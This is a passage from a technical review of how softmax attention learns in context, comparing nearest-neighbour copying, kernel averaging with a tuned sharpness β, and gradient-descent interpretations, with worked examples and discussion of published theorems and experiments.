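The theorem assumes much longer prompts and smaller learning rates than practical training would use. Its detailed version requires n to be at least 100√d and the learning rate to be at most 1/(840(n + 1)²). In eight dimensions, this means at least 283 examples and a learning rate of at most about 1.5 × 10⁻⁸. The experiments used 20 or 40 examples, a learning rate of 1 and random initial parameters, so they test whether the same solution appears well outside the theorem's conditions.

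Training produced the predicted solution in a layer trained with 20 examples in ten dimensions. The entries of the learned matrix were close to zero except on the two diagonal blocks that the theory predicts, and those in one block were about twice as large in magnitude as those in the other. In a separate experiment, Wu and Cao also trained the value matrix, starting from random values, and again recovered the predicted solution, so freezing that matrix seems to be a convenience for the proof.

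Their main extension is to the K nearest examples. A single attention step cannot handle this case for odd K above 1, so the layer takes K steps and appends its output to the prompt after each one. That output contains the running total of the labels and the position codes of the examples chosen so far. The learned mask also lowers the scores of those examples. Because μ is about 2β, this subtracts about 2 from a chosen example's inner product, which puts it below every example not yet chosen.

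On the four-example prompt, a sharp layer first selects the example at 10°. That example's score then falls from 0.985 to about −1.015, which is below even the 120° example's score of −0.5. The layer next selects the example at 30° and then the one at 60°, and the running total of their labels goes from +1 to 0 to −1. The majority label of the three nearest examples is therefore −1, although the nearest example's label is +1.

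Training covered only the first step, yet accuracy for K = 1, 3 and 5 approached 100% by the end of training. Layers that Wu and Cao trained to give the answer for K = 3 or 5 in one step did much worse. They describe their 1,000 test prompts as separated by 0.1 in distance, but their definition requires this margin between every two successive examples. Twenty random examples cannot meet that requirement, so the test must have used a looser condition.

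### Selecting a token by its margin

Training can also make attention select a single token when the target is not the nearest example. *Max-Margin Token Selection in Attention Mechanism* (2023) studies a trainable vector p that acts as the query and is compared with each token's key. Each token also has a value that determines how much the loss falls when the token gets more weight. Training therefore selects the token that reduces the loss most, which need not be the most similar one.

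When the analysis compares one best token with the rest, the gradient contains the factor w₁(1 − w₁), where w₁ is the best token's weight. This factor is positive while w₁ is strictly between 0 and 1, so training can keep lengthening p and sharpening the attention. The paper then compares the gradient with the max-margin direction, which separates the selected token's score from its competitors' scores by the largest amount for a given length of p.

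That direction can be far from the selected key. Suppose the keys are at 10° and 30° on the unit circle and the first is the useful one. The max-margin direction is then −70°, and a unit query in that direction scores the first key 0.347 higher than the second. A unit query pointing at the first key scores it only 0.060 higher. A freely trained query thus moves away from the second key, even if this lowers the first key's score.

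In the nearest-neighbour task, by contrast, each prompt supplies its own query, and symmetry prevents training from changing the query's direction. Training can only lengthen the query, which widens the existing gaps between the examples' attention scores. Training favours sharp attention in both settings, but it produces the nearest-neighbour rule only if the nearest example is also the one to attend to in order to reduce the loss.

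### How much depends on the assumptions

In both nearest-neighbour proofs, the training target is the nearest-neighbour prediction. The theorems therefore show that gradient descent can find the rule when the rule is correct, but they do not show that training on other tasks produces it. If the target is a true value and the example labels are noisy, the best β can be finite.

The gradient towards sharper weights is stronger when the labels are uncorrelated. If every pair of labels in a prompt has correlation ρ and the query's token has no weight, the part the labels share cancels out of the error because the weights sum to one, and the squared error is multiplied by 1 − ρ. At ρ = 0.9, the gradient is a tenth as strong, so reaching the same β takes about ten times as many steps. Real examples that are close together often share a label, so the gradient towards singling out the nearest one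 may be weaker.

The uniform distribution on the sphere guarantees that the learned similarity matches ordinary distance. In real data, some features matter more than others, and the layer must learn which ones. If the inputs vary more in some directions, the update may not be a multiple of the identity, and the reduction to two numbers fails. The proofs don't cover whether training would then find the right similarity before attention becomes sharp.

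The theorems also assume that every training step averages over all possible prompts, so they do not cover overfitting. In their experiments, however, Li and colleagues reused the same 10,000 prompts throughout training and still found low error on new prompts, though these were easy.

The biggest difference between these models and a language model is depth. *Training Dynamics of Softmax Self-Attention* (2026) reviews earlier convergence results for softmax attention and finds only two studies with several layers, both of which train the layers one at a time. In a full transformer, earlier layers change the vectors that later layers compare, and all the layers change during training. A layer might then reduce the loss by moving examples with the same label closer together instead of increasing β.

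*Softmax as Linear Attention in the Large-Prompt Regime* (2025) finds that a softmax layer approaches a linear counterpart as prompts get longer, so softmax does not by itself make a layer select one example. The paper uses this result to extend findings about training from linear attention to softmax attention.

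## When does averaging over several examples predict better?

Averaging can predict better than copying when labels are noisy. Copying the nearest example's label also copies all of its noise. Averaging cancels part of the noise but includes labels from inputs where the true answer is different. The best sharpness β balances these two errors and is usually finite.

### The trade-off in β

Suppose each label is y_i = f(x_i) + ε_i, where f is the true function and the noise terms ε_i are independent, with mean zero and variance σ². For fixed inputs, the expected squared error of the softmax average is

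(Σ_i w_i f(x_i) − f(q))² + σ² Σ_i w_i².

The first term is the squared bias, which comes from using labels at other inputs. The second is the variance, which comes from the noise. The variance is σ²/m with equal weights on m examples and rises to σ² when all the weight is on one example. Raising β concentrates the weights, which always increases the variance and usually reduces the bias.

Take the earlier prompt again, with the query at 0° and examples at 10°, 30°, 60° and 120°. Let the true function be the first coordinate of the input, so that the right answer is 1 and the examples' true values are 0.985, 0.866, 0.5 and −0.5. With noise of standard deviation 0.5, the errors are:

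| β | Squared bias | Variance | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.289 | 0.063 | 0.351 |
| 1 | 0.082 | 0.074 | 0.156 |
| 2.7 | 0.019 | 0.099 | 0.117 |
| 5 | 0.007 | 0.122 | 0.129 |
| 20 | 0.001 | 0.211 | 0.212 |
| No limit (copying) | 0.000 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

The error is lowest at a β of about 2.7, where the nearest example has half the weight. Copying that example's label more than doubles the error, even though its noise-free value is almost exactly right. If the standard deviation of the noise falls from 0.5 to 0.1, the best β rises to about 11 and the advantage over copying shrinks, with an error of 0.0084 at the best β and 0.0102 from copying. Making the function five times as steep while leaving the noise at 0.5 would give the same best β, because the best β depends only on the ratio of steepness to noise.

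Averaging can help even when the labels have no noise, because the errors of neighbours on opposite sides of the query can partly cancel. If the true value equals the angle in degrees, examples at 10° and −12° have labels 10 and −12, and the right answer at 0° is 0. Copying the nearer label predicts 10, an error of 10, while averaging the two labels predicts −1, an error of 1.

### Twice the best possible error

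For class labels, a classical result limits how much copying can lose. In *Nearest Neighbor Pattern Classification* (1967), Cover and Hart proved that, as the number of examples grows, the error rate of the nearest-neighbour rule tends to a limit R that satisfies

R* ≤ R ≤ 2R*(1 − R*),

where R* is the lowest error rate that any rule could achieve. The limit is therefore at most twice the best possible.

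With two classes and enough examples, the nearest example is so close to the query that their labels are effectively independent draws with the same probabilities. Let r be the probability of the less likely class at the query. The best rule predicts the more likely class and errs with probability r, so its error rate over all queries, R*, is the average of r. The nearest-neighbour rule errs when the two labels differ, which has probability 2r(1 − r). Averaged over queries, this is 2R* minus twice the average of r². The average of r² is at least R*², so the nearest-neighbour rule's error rate is at most 2R*(1 − R*).

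If every label has a 10% chance of being flipped, copying the nearest example's label is wrong 18% of the time. Noise in either the query's label or the copied label can cause a mistake, but only the noise in the query's label is unavoidable. A majority vote of three equally close neighbours cuts the error to 12.2%, and a vote of five cuts it to 10.7%. In the limit, copying does as well as the best possible rule if the labels have no noise (R* = 0) or are fair coin flips (R* = 1/2).

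Cover and Hart's proof required conditions on the distribution of inputs and labels, such as probabilities that change continuously with the input. Devroye (1981), in *On the Inequality of Cover and Hart in Nearest Neighbor Discrimination*, gave two proofs that don't need these conditions. To close the remaining gap to R*, a rule has to use more neighbours as the number of examples n grows. *Rates of Convergence for Nearest Neighbor Classification* (2014) describes such rules and traces the study of their limits back to Fix and Hodges.

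The bound may not hold for a short prompt in high dimension, because even the nearest example can be far from the query. Among 100 random unit vectors in 64 dimensions, the nearest is typically at a distance of about 1.2 from the query, compared with 1.4 for an average one. The label probabilities at the nearest example may then differ from those at the query, and the error can exceed twice the best possible.

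### Pretraining as a search for the bandwidth

An attention layer could learn the right amount of averaging from its training tasks. Collins and colleagues (NeurIPS 2024) studied this by asking which attention matrix minimises the pretraining loss. They did not analyse the steps of training.

Each prompt in their setting has a newly drawn function f, n inputs with noisy labels, and a query. The loss is the average squared difference between the layer's prediction and f(q). The functions share a limit L on how fast they can change:

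f(x) − f(x′) ≤ L‖x − x′‖ for every pair of inputs.

The smallest such L is the function's Lipschitz constant. The main theorem covers two families of functions. The first is the affine functions, which have a constant slope and an offset. Functions in the second have a crease through the centre of the sphere, with a different slope on each side. Collins and colleagues call this family the ReLU class, after the max(z, 0) function that produces the crease. In both families, the slopes and offset are drawn uniformly between −L and L.

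When the inputs are uniform on the sphere, the best query-key matrix is provably a multiple of the identity. Any rotation would centre the weights on a point other than the query. The average would then vary just as much but correlate less with the right answer, because function values are more alike at nearby points. If the inputs come from a stretched sphere and the functions are stretched to match, the best matrix undoes the stretch. Minimising the pretraining loss then only has to set the inverse temperature β, which amounts to choosing the bandwidth of a kernel regression.

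Two extreme cases show why no single bandwidth suits every task:

- If every function is constant, the best β is 0. The layer then averages all n labels, and its error is σ²/n.
- If the label is constant on each example's Voronoi cell and changes freely between cells, the best layer attends only to the nearest example. Its error is σ², and no other example can reduce it.

The second case assumes that the cells are those of the prompt's own examples, with one example in each. If the label were instead constant over larger regions, each containing many examples, averaging within a region would reduce the noise. The earlier training results, in which the nearest-neighbour rule was optimal, belong to the second case because they used independent labels and a target without noise.

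### The bounds on the best β

Between the extremes, Collins and colleagues bound the best β in terms of a single ratio, A = nL²/σ². Their Theorem 3.4 states that for the ReLU class, up to constants that depend only on d,

A^(1/(d+2)) ≤ β ≤ A^(2/(d+2)).

The best attention is therefore sharper when there are more examples or the function is steeper, and averages more broadly when there is more noise. The theorem assumes that n is large enough and that σ² lies between about n^(−d/2) and nL².

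The bounds on the optimal β come from estimates of the squared bias and the variance. The squared bias is at most about L²/β, since the weights fall off over a distance of 1/√β and the function changes by at most L times that distance. About nβ^(−d/2) examples share the weight, so the variance is about σ²β^(d/2)/n. The sum of these estimates is smallest when β is around A^(2/(d+2)), where it is about L²A^(−2/(d+2)). The error at the optimal β is therefore at most about this level. If β were too large, the variance alone would exceed this level, which gives the upper bound. If β were too small, the squared bias would exceed it, which gives the lower bound. This second step uses a lower estimate of the squared bias, about L²/β², which is smaller than L²/β, so the two bounds on β have different exponents.

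In five dimensions the exponents are 1/7 and 2/7, so a hundredfold increase in n raises the lower bound by a factor of 1.9 and the upper bound by a factor of 3.7. Doubling L, or halving the standard deviation of the noise, raises them by factors of 1.2 and 1.5. The optimal β is thus rather insensitive to the task in high dimension, although the theorem does not give its actual value because the constants are unknown.

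The affine class has a lower exponent of 1/(d + 4). Its upper exponent differs between the statement and the proof in the appendix (0.26 and 0.31 for d = 5). Attention suits affine functions better because neighbours on opposite sides of the query cancel each other's errors. The remaining bias comes from the curvature of the sphere and shrinks faster as β grows.

The proof also uses d as the dimension of the sphere when counting nearby examples, although the surface has dimension d − 1. On a circle, for instance, the number of examples that share the weight falls like 1/√β, not 1/β as in the proof. The conclusion still seems to hold, because a rough recount for long prompts gives a best β of order A^(2/(d+2)) for the ReLU class and A^(2/(d+3)) for the affine class, both within the stated ranges.

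### More examples, but not the nearest-neighbour rule

When labels are noisy, a layer with the best β moves further from the nearest-neighbour rule as the prompt gets longer, even though the best β grows. Isolating the nearest of n random examples takes a β that grows like n^(2/(d−1)) (see the section on longer prompts), but the best β grows at most like n^(2/(d+2)). As n grows, the layer therefore averages over more examples from a smaller neighbourhood.

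The difference is largest in low dimension. Consider random examples on a circle, noise of standard deviation 0.5, and a true function that rises by 1 per unit of distance on both sides of the query. This is the least favourable function with L = 1, because every neighbour errs in the same direction. The approximate optimum is:

| Examples | Best β | Effective number averaged | Error at best β | Error of copying |
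|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 44 | 9 | 0.044 | 0.252 |
| 1,000 | 202 | 40 | 0.009 | 0.250 |
| 10,000 | 938 | 184 | 0.002 | 0.250 |

(The effective number is 1/Σw_i², the number of equally weighted examples that would give the same variance.)

Here the best β grows like n^(2/3), but it would have to grow like n² to isolate the nearest example. Copying the nearest example's label gains almost nothing from more examples, because a closer neighbour's label is just as noisy.

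When only the maximum slope of f is known, a well-chosen β makes the layer about as accurate as any method can be. *Efficient and Minimax Optimal In-context Nonparametric Regression with Transformers* (2026) gives n^(−2α/(2α+d)) as the best possible worst-case rate for functions of smoothness α. A bound on the slope corresponds to α = 1, where the rate is n^(−2/(d+2)), the same as in the upper estimate of Collins and colleagues. Smoother functions allow faster rates, and the 2026 paper constructs transformers that reach them by fitting a polynomial around the query, which works better for these functions than copying one example or averaging several.

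### Training on the wrong tasks

After pretraining, β is fixed, so it suits new tasks only if their steepness and noise are similar to those of the pretraining tasks. Collins and colleagues prove a precise version of this in Theorem 3.5 for a layer whose β is optimal for the ReLU class at some L.

On any new function with the same L, the error is at most of order L²/A^(1/(d+2)), which goes to zero as the prompt grows. On ReLU tasks with a larger constant L′, the error is at least of order L′²/A^(2/(d+2)), because the layer averages over too wide a region. In five dimensions, functions ten times as steep raise the squared bias a hundredfold. If β were chosen again for the steeper functions, the error would grow only about 27-fold. If L′ is smaller than L, the layer averages too few labels, and noise keeps the error at least of order A^(d/(2(d+2)))/n, even if the new function is constant.

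Collins and colleagues conclude that learning the right L is both sufficient and necessary for good predictions on new tasks. Sufficiency is well supported, because the result covers every function with the same L. The support for necessity is weaker. The lower bound for a mismatched layer has a different exponent from the upper bound for a matched one, so the theorem shows a definite penalty only when L′ is far from L.

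The layer also uses the same β for every prompt, even when the training tasks differ. If half the training functions are nearly flat and half are steep, the best single β makes the weights too sharp for the flat functions and too broad for the steep ones. The layer in this model cannot estimate L or σ from the prompt and adjust β to match.

### Experiments with d = 5

Collins and colleagues trained on the ReLU class and on cosine functions of the form cos(L w·x), where w is a random direction. The inputs were five-dimensional. They started from L = 1, σ = 0.01 and n = 20, and varied one of these at a time. They repeated each run ten times and tracked the largest stretching factor of the attention matrix, which plays the role of β.

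That factor rose with L for both families, on uniform inputs and on inputs that favoured some directions. During training, it grew more slowly when the noise was larger and faster when there were more examples. These changes all match the direction the theorem predicts, but they don't test the exponents. The differences in growth speed are also weaker evidence than differences between final values, because the theorem concerns only the minimum of the loss.

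A second set of experiments, with 200 examples and σ = 0.01, tested transfer between tasks. Layers trained on affine, ReLU or cosine functions with L = 1 performed similarly on all three families. On cosine functions with L = 1, layers trained on cosines with L = 0.1 or L = 10 performed much worse than one trained with L = 1. (This last layer was trained on affine functions according to the text, but on cosines according to the caption.) The results suggest that a function's steepness matters more than its shape, at least for a single layer that can only average.

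*Softmax ≥ Linear* (2025) later found a similar benefit for classification. In its experiments, trained softmax attention did better than linear attention partly because it learned its kernel width. Its other advantage was a step size that adapts to the prompt, but this helped little when the width was fixed far from its best value.

### Linear attention and irrelevant features

Attention without the softmax has no bandwidth. Linear attention predicts Σ_i y_i x_iᵀMq, so scaling M leaves the relative sizes of the terms unchanged. By Theorem 3.6, the error of linear attention on the ReLU class is at least of order L² for any M and any number of examples in the prompt. The softmax layer's error tends to zero as the prompt grows.

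Much of this difference comes from the functions' random offset, which lies between −L and L and has variance L²/3. On inputs spread evenly over the sphere, the linear weights x_iᵀMq average to zero, so the layer cannot reproduce a constant label. This alone causes an error of at least L²/3. Softmax weights sum to one, so they reproduce any constant exactly. The theorem therefore shows the advantage of normalised weights as much as that of an adjustable bandwidth, and it doesn't show that linear attention would fail on functions without an offset.

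Softmax attention can also learn which directions to ignore. In Theorem 4.4, the labels are linear functions of only k of the d input directions. The inputs also vary in the other directions, possibly by much more. The best matrix is then a positive multiple of the projection onto the k relevant directions. In effect, the layer measures distance only along the directions that affect the label, so more examples count as close.

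The theorem requires either noiseless labels or prompts of exactly two examples, and it covers only symmetric matrices of limited scale. When the relevant features are rescaled to length one, this limit is equivalent to β ≤ 1, so no example can have more than e² (about 7.4) times the weight of another. The theorem therefore shows which features a broad average should use, but it does not cover attention sharp enough to copy a label.

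In experiments, Collins and colleagues trained attention layers on affine, quadratic and cosine functions, using prompts of 50 examples and inputs with ten directions, only two of which were relevant. Softmax attention recovered the relevant directions for all three families, and its error on new tasks fell as it did so. Linear attention did not recover them for any family.

### When the query itself is noisy

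Averaging can also help when every label is exact. Suppose the query is a noisy copy of one example's input, as in Chedid's interpretation of attention, and the task is to predict that example's label. The nearest example may not be the source. If all the example inputs have the same length and are equally likely to be the source, each example's attention weight at β = 1/v, where v is the variance of the noise in each coordinate, is the probability that it is the source given the query. The best prediction under squared error is the posterior mean, which is the average of the labels weighted by these probabilities.

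In classification, too, the best guess can differ from the nearest example's label. In the prompt on the circle with labels +1, −1, −1 and +1, a noise variance of 1 corresponds to β = 1. The example at 10° is then the most likely source, with probability 0.37, but the two negative examples have a combined probability of 0.55, so the best guess is negative. The layer's output at β = 1 is also negative, so it matches the best guess even though it is an error under the nearest-neighbour rule. With a noise variance of 0.05, β is 20 and the nearest example is the source with probability 0.91, so the best guess agrees with the nearest-neighbour rule.

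*In-context denoising with one-layer transformers* (Smart, Bietti and Sengupta, 2025) studies a related task without labels. The prompt contains clean vectors from some distribution, and the query is a noisy version of a new vector from the same distribution. The layer has to recover the clean version of the query. The paper proves that if the clean vectors lie on a sphere centred on the origin, softmax attention with β = 1/v converges to the best possible answer as the prompt grows. The softmax average over the examples approximates an integral over the unknown distribution.

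This best β does not depend on the number of examples. As the prompt grows, the weight on each example tends to zero. This is desirable here because the source is usually not in the prompt, whereas it would be a failure if the aim were to copy one of the examples. Adding examples only makes the approximation of the distribution more accurate.

Smart and colleagues found that training came close to the predicted solution. They used 16-dimensional vectors, prompts of 500 examples and a noise variance of 0.1, for which the theorem gives β = 10. On data from spheres, the trained layer had nearly the lowest possible error, and its matrices were close to multiples of the identity. Its β differed somewhat from 10, but a smaller β barely changes the loss when a larger scale in the value matrix compensates for it.

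They also trained on eight clusters, each with a variance of 0.02 around a centre on the unit sphere. The learned β was about 5.1. The width of the clusters explains part of the difference from 10, because the exact formula for such data replaces 1/v with 1/(v + 0.02), which is about 8.3. The theorem's assumption of equal lengths also fails here, so 10 was only an approximate target.

The result depends on applying the average only once. Smart and colleagues show that repeating the step, as associative memories usually do to retrieve a stored pattern, can make the estimate worse. Repeated updates can move the output to a point that no longer depends on the query.

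### The best temperature after a change in the data

A fixed β can become wrong when the data change, and one remedy is to adjust it at test time. *Optimal Attention Temperature Improves the Robustness of In-Context Learning under Distribution Shift* (Demir and Doğan, 2025, revised 2026) derives the best temperature for a simplified layer, in which softmax is replaced by an approximation that keeps the weights normalised and is easier to analyse. The derivation is for labels that are linear functions of Gaussian inputs plus noise, with the prompt length and the dimension growing together.

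The expected error is then a quadratic function of the inverse temperature, β = 1/τ:

error = Pβ² − Qβ + constant.

Here P and Q depend on the trained matrices and on the means and variances of the test data. If both are positive, the error is lowest at β = Q/(2P), so the optimal temperature is τ = 2P/Q.

The formula becomes simple when all directions are alike. Suppose the training inputs and the coefficients of the linear function both have variance 1, and in the test data these variances are a and b. With label noise of variance σ² and a prompt of length l, which counts the query, the optimal temperature is

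τ = c · (a + (σ²/b + ad)/l),

where c depends on the trained matrices and is about 1 in this setting.

For d = 50, l = 500, a = b = 1 and σ = 0.1, the temperature τ is about 1.1. Doubling the input variance raises τ to 2.2, mostly because the scores typically double too, and doubling the temperature cancels that change. Label noise has a much smaller effect in this example. Raising σ from 0.1 to 5 increases τ only from 1.10 to 1.15, even though the noise then has half the variance of the signal. In a prompt of length 50, the same increase in σ raises τ from 2.0 to 2.5, because fewer examples are available to average out the noise.

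This agrees with Collins and colleagues that the best β is lower for noisier labels and higher for longer prompts, but the mechanism is different. In the approximation, the prediction changes linearly with β, so the error grows without limit as β becomes very large. With real softmax, the prediction would approach the label of the top-scoring example. We therefore can't use the approximation to determine when copying that label is better than averaging.

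In simulations of the simplified layer with d = 50, the predicted errors closely matched the measured ones. Changing the input covariance raised the error, and using the optimal temperature brought it back close to that of the best linear estimator. When the prompt length equalled the dimension, the optimal temperature also closed the gap that opened as label noise increased. Demir and Doğan also report linear regression experiments with GPT-2, which has ordinary softmax attention and many layers.

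Their test on natural language used Llama2-7B, a 2023 language model, and science questions from the SciQ dataset. They gave some of the examples in the prompt wrong but relevant ("noisy") answers and measured exact-match accuracy, averaged over 12 runs. One experiment varied the number of examples while keeping 60% of them noisy, and the other varied the share of noisy answers among six examples. Adjusting the temperature improved accuracy in both, and the best temperature rose with the share of noisy answers.

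The exact formula doesn't apply to such a model, so Demir and Doğan used a rule of thumb based on it, setting the temperature in proportion to the variance of the attention scores divided by their mean. They changed the temperature in every layer at once, including in heads that may play no part in reading the examples' answers. The improvement is consistent with averaging over noisy labels, but broader attention could also have helped in other ways, such as by changing how the model reads the question.

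## When does softmax attention act as a linear or gradient-based rule instead?

Softmax attention acts as a linear rule when its weights are nearly equal and, under some assumptions, when the prompt is very long. The prediction then depends on all the examples rather than on a single neighbour. The main alternative to the nearest-neighbour account is based on these cases and describes attention as a step of gradient descent on the in-context examples.

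### Attention as a step of gradient descent

Suppose the labels are linear in the inputs, y_i = a·x_i, with a new unknown vector a in every prompt. A natural way to predict is to estimate a from the examples. Gradient descent starts from a = 0 and moves a in the direction that reduces the squared error fastest. On the loss (1/2n) Σ_i (a·x_i − y_i)², one step with learning rate η gives a = (η/n) Σ_i y_i x_i, so the prediction is

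ŷ = (η/n) Σ_i y_i (x_i·q).

This is the linear attention described earlier, with η/n as its scale. *Transformers learn in-context by gradient descent* (von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues, 2022) gives matrices that make one linear attention layer perform exactly this step. *One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner* (Mahankali, Hashimoto and Ma, 2023) proves that, for such a layer trained on linear regression data, the parameters with the lowest pretraining loss implement one gradient step.

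A gradient step can extrapolate, unlike the nearest-neighbour rule. If the inputs 1 and 2 have labels 3 and 6, the correct prediction for a query at 10 is 30. One gradient step with η = 0.4 gives a = 3 and predicts 30, while the nearest-neighbour rule predicts 6. The gradient step also uses examples that point away from the query. Their scores are negative, so their labels count with the opposite sign, which is correct for a linear function.

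### What softmax does at small β

When β times the spread of the scores is well below one, exp(βs) is close to 1 + βs. The attention weights are then approximately

w_i ≈ (1/n)(1 + β(s_i − s̄)),

where s̄ is the plain average of the scores. With s_i = q·x_i, the prediction becomes

ŷ ≈ ȳ + (β/n) Σ_i y_i (x_i − x̄)·q,

where ȳ is the average label and x̄ the average input. The second term is a gradient step with learning rate β, on inputs from which the average has been subtracted.

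For the earlier prompt with four examples on a circle, the average label is zero and the gradient term is −0.22β. At β = 0.1 this gives −0.022, close to the exact prediction of −0.021, but at β = 1 it gives −0.22, while the exact prediction is −0.10.

A single softmax head cannot take the gradient step without also adding the average label. *In-Context Linear Regression Demystified* (He, Pan and colleagues, 2025) reports that two heads can avoid adding it, in one-layer models trained on linear regression from random starting weights. Each prompt had 40 examples with Gaussian inputs in five dimensions and a noise variance of 0.1. The two heads learned β of about 0.13 and −0.13, and the model multiplied their outputs by about 3.5 and −3.5.

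Subtracting one head from the other cancels the average label and every even power of β. The remainder is close to a gradient step with learning rate 2 × 3.5 × 0.13, or about 0.91. The theory of He and colleagues gives 1/(1 + (1 + σ²)d/n), which is 0.88 here. Models with more heads learned nearly the same predictor, and all of them beat the single-head model.

The single head learned a larger β, about 0.52. The paper's approximate loss explains the difference. With the product of β and the output multiplier fixed, the error from finite prompts is proportional to exp(dβ²)/β² for one head and sinh(dβ²)/β² for two. The one-head error is smallest at β = 1/√d, which is about 0.45 for d = 5. A smaller β needs a larger output multiplier, which amplifies the noise in the average label. Two heads cancel that noise, so their error keeps falling as β approaches zero.

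Even the single head is far from the nearest-neighbour rule. At β = 1/√d, the scaled scores of Gaussian inputs have a standard deviation of about one, so the average effectively uses roughly n/e examples, more than a third of the prompt.

However, the two-head model extrapolates only over a limited range. For a typical query, its scaled scores have a standard deviation of about 0.29, which is small enough for the linear approximation to hold. For a query ten times as long, the standard deviation is 2.9, so each head puts most of its weight on a few examples and the prediction stops growing in proportion to the query.

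### Long prompts at a fixed β

A softmax layer can also give a linear output when β is not small. Suppose the inputs are Gaussian with mean zero and covariance Σ, and n grows while β stays fixed. By the law of large numbers, the softmax average tends to

E[y exp(βq·x)] / E[exp(βq·x)].

In one dimension with variance 1, the density of x is proportional to exp(−x²/2). Multiplying it by exp(βqx) and completing the square gives a multiple of exp(−(x − βq)²/2), which is the same bell curve centred at βq. In d dimensions, the exponential weighting moves the mean of the inputs from zero to βΣq and leaves their covariance Σ unchanged.

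If y = a·x, the prediction therefore tends to β a·Σq, which is linear in the query. If Σ is the identity, multiplying the output by 1/β makes the prediction exact. Any positive β works equally well in this limit, so the loss no longer determines how sharp attention should be. With finite prompts, the best sharpness depends on the error terms above.

A prediction that is linear in the query is weak evidence for gradient descent, because a local average can also be linear in the query. For inputs spread uniformly over the unit sphere in three dimensions, the weighted mean of the inputs is parallel to q by symmetry and equals (coth β − 1/β)q. At β = 5 this is 0.80q, so on a linear task y = a·x the layer predicts 0.80 a·q.

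Nonlinear tasks distinguish the two descriptions better. On the sphere, a sharper average follows a smooth nonlinear function more closely. A linear rule cannot do this, however many examples it has, and a lower bound by Collins and colleagues makes the limitation precise for one class of functions. With Gaussian inputs, raising β doesn't narrow the average, because the extra weight on long vectors exactly offsets the narrowing of the Gaussian kernel. For y = x² in one dimension, the prediction tends to β²q² + 1 as the number of examples grows, which is neither linear in q nor a local estimate of q².

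*Softmax as Linear Attention in the Large-Prompt Regime*, which Boursier and Boyer published in December 2025, bounds the distance from this limit. The paper represents a prompt as a probability measure over tokens, so that finite and infinite prompts fit the same formula. For inputs whose tails are no heavier than a Gaussian's, the expected squared difference between the two outputs is at most

c₁σ⁶ ln(n) / n^(c₂/σ²),

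where σ ≥ 1 measures the spread of the inputs, and c₁ and c₂ depend on the dimension and the attention matrices. Doubling σ divides the exponent by four, so convergence can be very slow.

A similar bound holds for the gradients, which lets Boursier and Boyer transfer results about training. For noiseless linear regression with Gaussian inputs and a suitable small initialisation, they prove that a softmax layer trained on long enough prompts comes arbitrarily close to the lowest possible error. The theorem doesn't give the required length. In their experiments in five dimensions, linear attention had a lower error than softmax throughout, though the gap narrowed as prompts got longer.

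In *Token Sample Complexity of Attention*, Bohbot, Letrouit and colleagues (2025) show how strongly sharpness slows this convergence. They study self-attention, in which the queries come from the same tokens as the keys, and measure the error in averages of the output. For Gaussian tokens, the predicted error falls like n to the power −1/(2(1 + H²)), where H is the largest stretching factor of Σ^(1/2)MΣ^(1/2) and M is the combined query-key matrix. If Σ is the identity and M is β times the identity, H equals β. Halving the predicted error then takes 4 times as many tokens at β near zero, 16 times at β = 1, about 1,000 times at β = 2 and about a million times at β = 3. Their simulations in four dimensions agreed with the predicted exponents over a wide range, but the paper leaves open whether the bound is tight.

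The reason is the effective number of examples, which for Gaussian inputs is about n · exp(−β² qᵀΣq) as long as that value is large. A typical query in five dimensions has squared length 5, so at β = 1 a prompt of 1,000 examples averages over only about seven. If β is larger still, the moved bell curve lies beyond almost every example in the prompt, and the layer copies the label of the highest-scoring example, which is the one farthest out in the query's direction and usually not the one nearest to the query.

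*Multi-layer Cross-attention is Provably Optimal for Multi-modal In-context Learning* (Barnfield, Sen and Sur, 2026) proves a matching equivalence for Gaussian data and fixed parameters. In the limit of an infinite prompt, a softmax layer with any finite number of heads makes the same prediction as its normalised linear counterpart, apart from a possible constant. Including the query's own token makes no difference, because its share of the weight vanishes as the prompt grows.

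Softmax layers therefore have the same weaknesses as linear ones. Barnfield and colleagues study inputs with covariance I + mmᵀ, where each prompt has a new direction m and the correct coefficient vector is proportional to m/(1 + ‖m‖²). If ‖m‖ is always 1, one layer can learn to divide by 2. That layer would still divide by 2 on a prompt with ‖m‖ = 3, where it should divide by 10, so its prediction would be five times too large. They prove that no single linear or softmax layer solves the task when ‖m‖ varies continuously between prompts. The proof assumes fixed parameters, so it does not rule out a layer whose β grows with the prompt.

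### Gradient descent with a kernel

The gradient account also extends to nonlinear tasks, by applying gradient descent to a whole function instead of a vector of coefficients. The function f starts at zero, and each example moves it towards that example's label, with a kernel k that sets how far the change spreads. One step gives

f(q) = (η/n) Σ_i y_i k(x_i, q).

Cheng, Chen and Sra (2023) showed in *Transformers Implement Functional Gradient Descent to Learn Non-Linear Functions In Context* that attention with an exponential kernel performs one step of functional gradient descent per layer. Softmax attention differs only in that it divides by the sum of the kernel values.

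Dragutinović, Saxe and Singh (2025), in *Softmax ≥ Linear*, interpret this division as a learning rate that adapts to the prompt. In their classification setting, a label is a vector with a 1 for the right class and zeros elsewhere. The initial function gives all C classes the same probability, so the gradient for each example is 1/C minus its label vector. The 1/C term shifts every class equally and has no effect on the final probabilities. For unit vectors, the step then gives each class a score of

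c × (total attention weight on the examples of that class),

and a final softmax converts the scores to probabilities. The constant c sets how confident the prediction is. The learning rate is proportional to 1/Σ_j exp(β x_j·q), so it is lower when many examples are close to the query. As before, β sets the width of the kernel.

The same formula is c times a kernel regression on the class labels. As β grows, the highest score goes to the nearest example's class. The layer can therefore be described both as a kernel gradient step and as a nearest-neighbour rule, and the learned β determines whether it blends the examples' labels or copies the nearest one's.

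Dragutinović and colleagues tested this on prompts with five hidden class vectors, drawn at random from the unit sphere. Each of the 100 examples, 20 per class, was labelled with the class whose vector was nearest. On each prompt, the trained layer's loss, entropy and probability for the correct class closely matched those of the formula. This confirms that the weight matrices took the expected form, but it is not evidence for the gradient interpretation over kernel regression, because the two make identical predictions.

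In three dimensions, the learned constants correspond to c of about 7 and β of about 11. If the examples were evenly spread, the average would effectively include about nine of them. The layer averages the labels of several examples even though the labels have no noise, probably because the nearest example can lie across a class border and the training loss heavily penalizes confident mistakes. Attention became much sharper in two dimensions, and it was broader in higher dimensions because fewer examples lie close to the query.

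A kernel gradient step with the best fixed learning rate was almost as accurate as the trained layer but had a higher loss. A fixed learning rate makes the prediction too confident in crowded regions, which often contain several classes. Softmax avoids this by dividing by the kernel sum.

Some training runs produced the opposite strategy, most often when there were few classes. The layer attended to the examples farthest from the query and subtracted their labels to rule out those classes. Such a layer can have very sharp attention and predict well while giving the nearest example almost no weight.

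### Telling the rules apart

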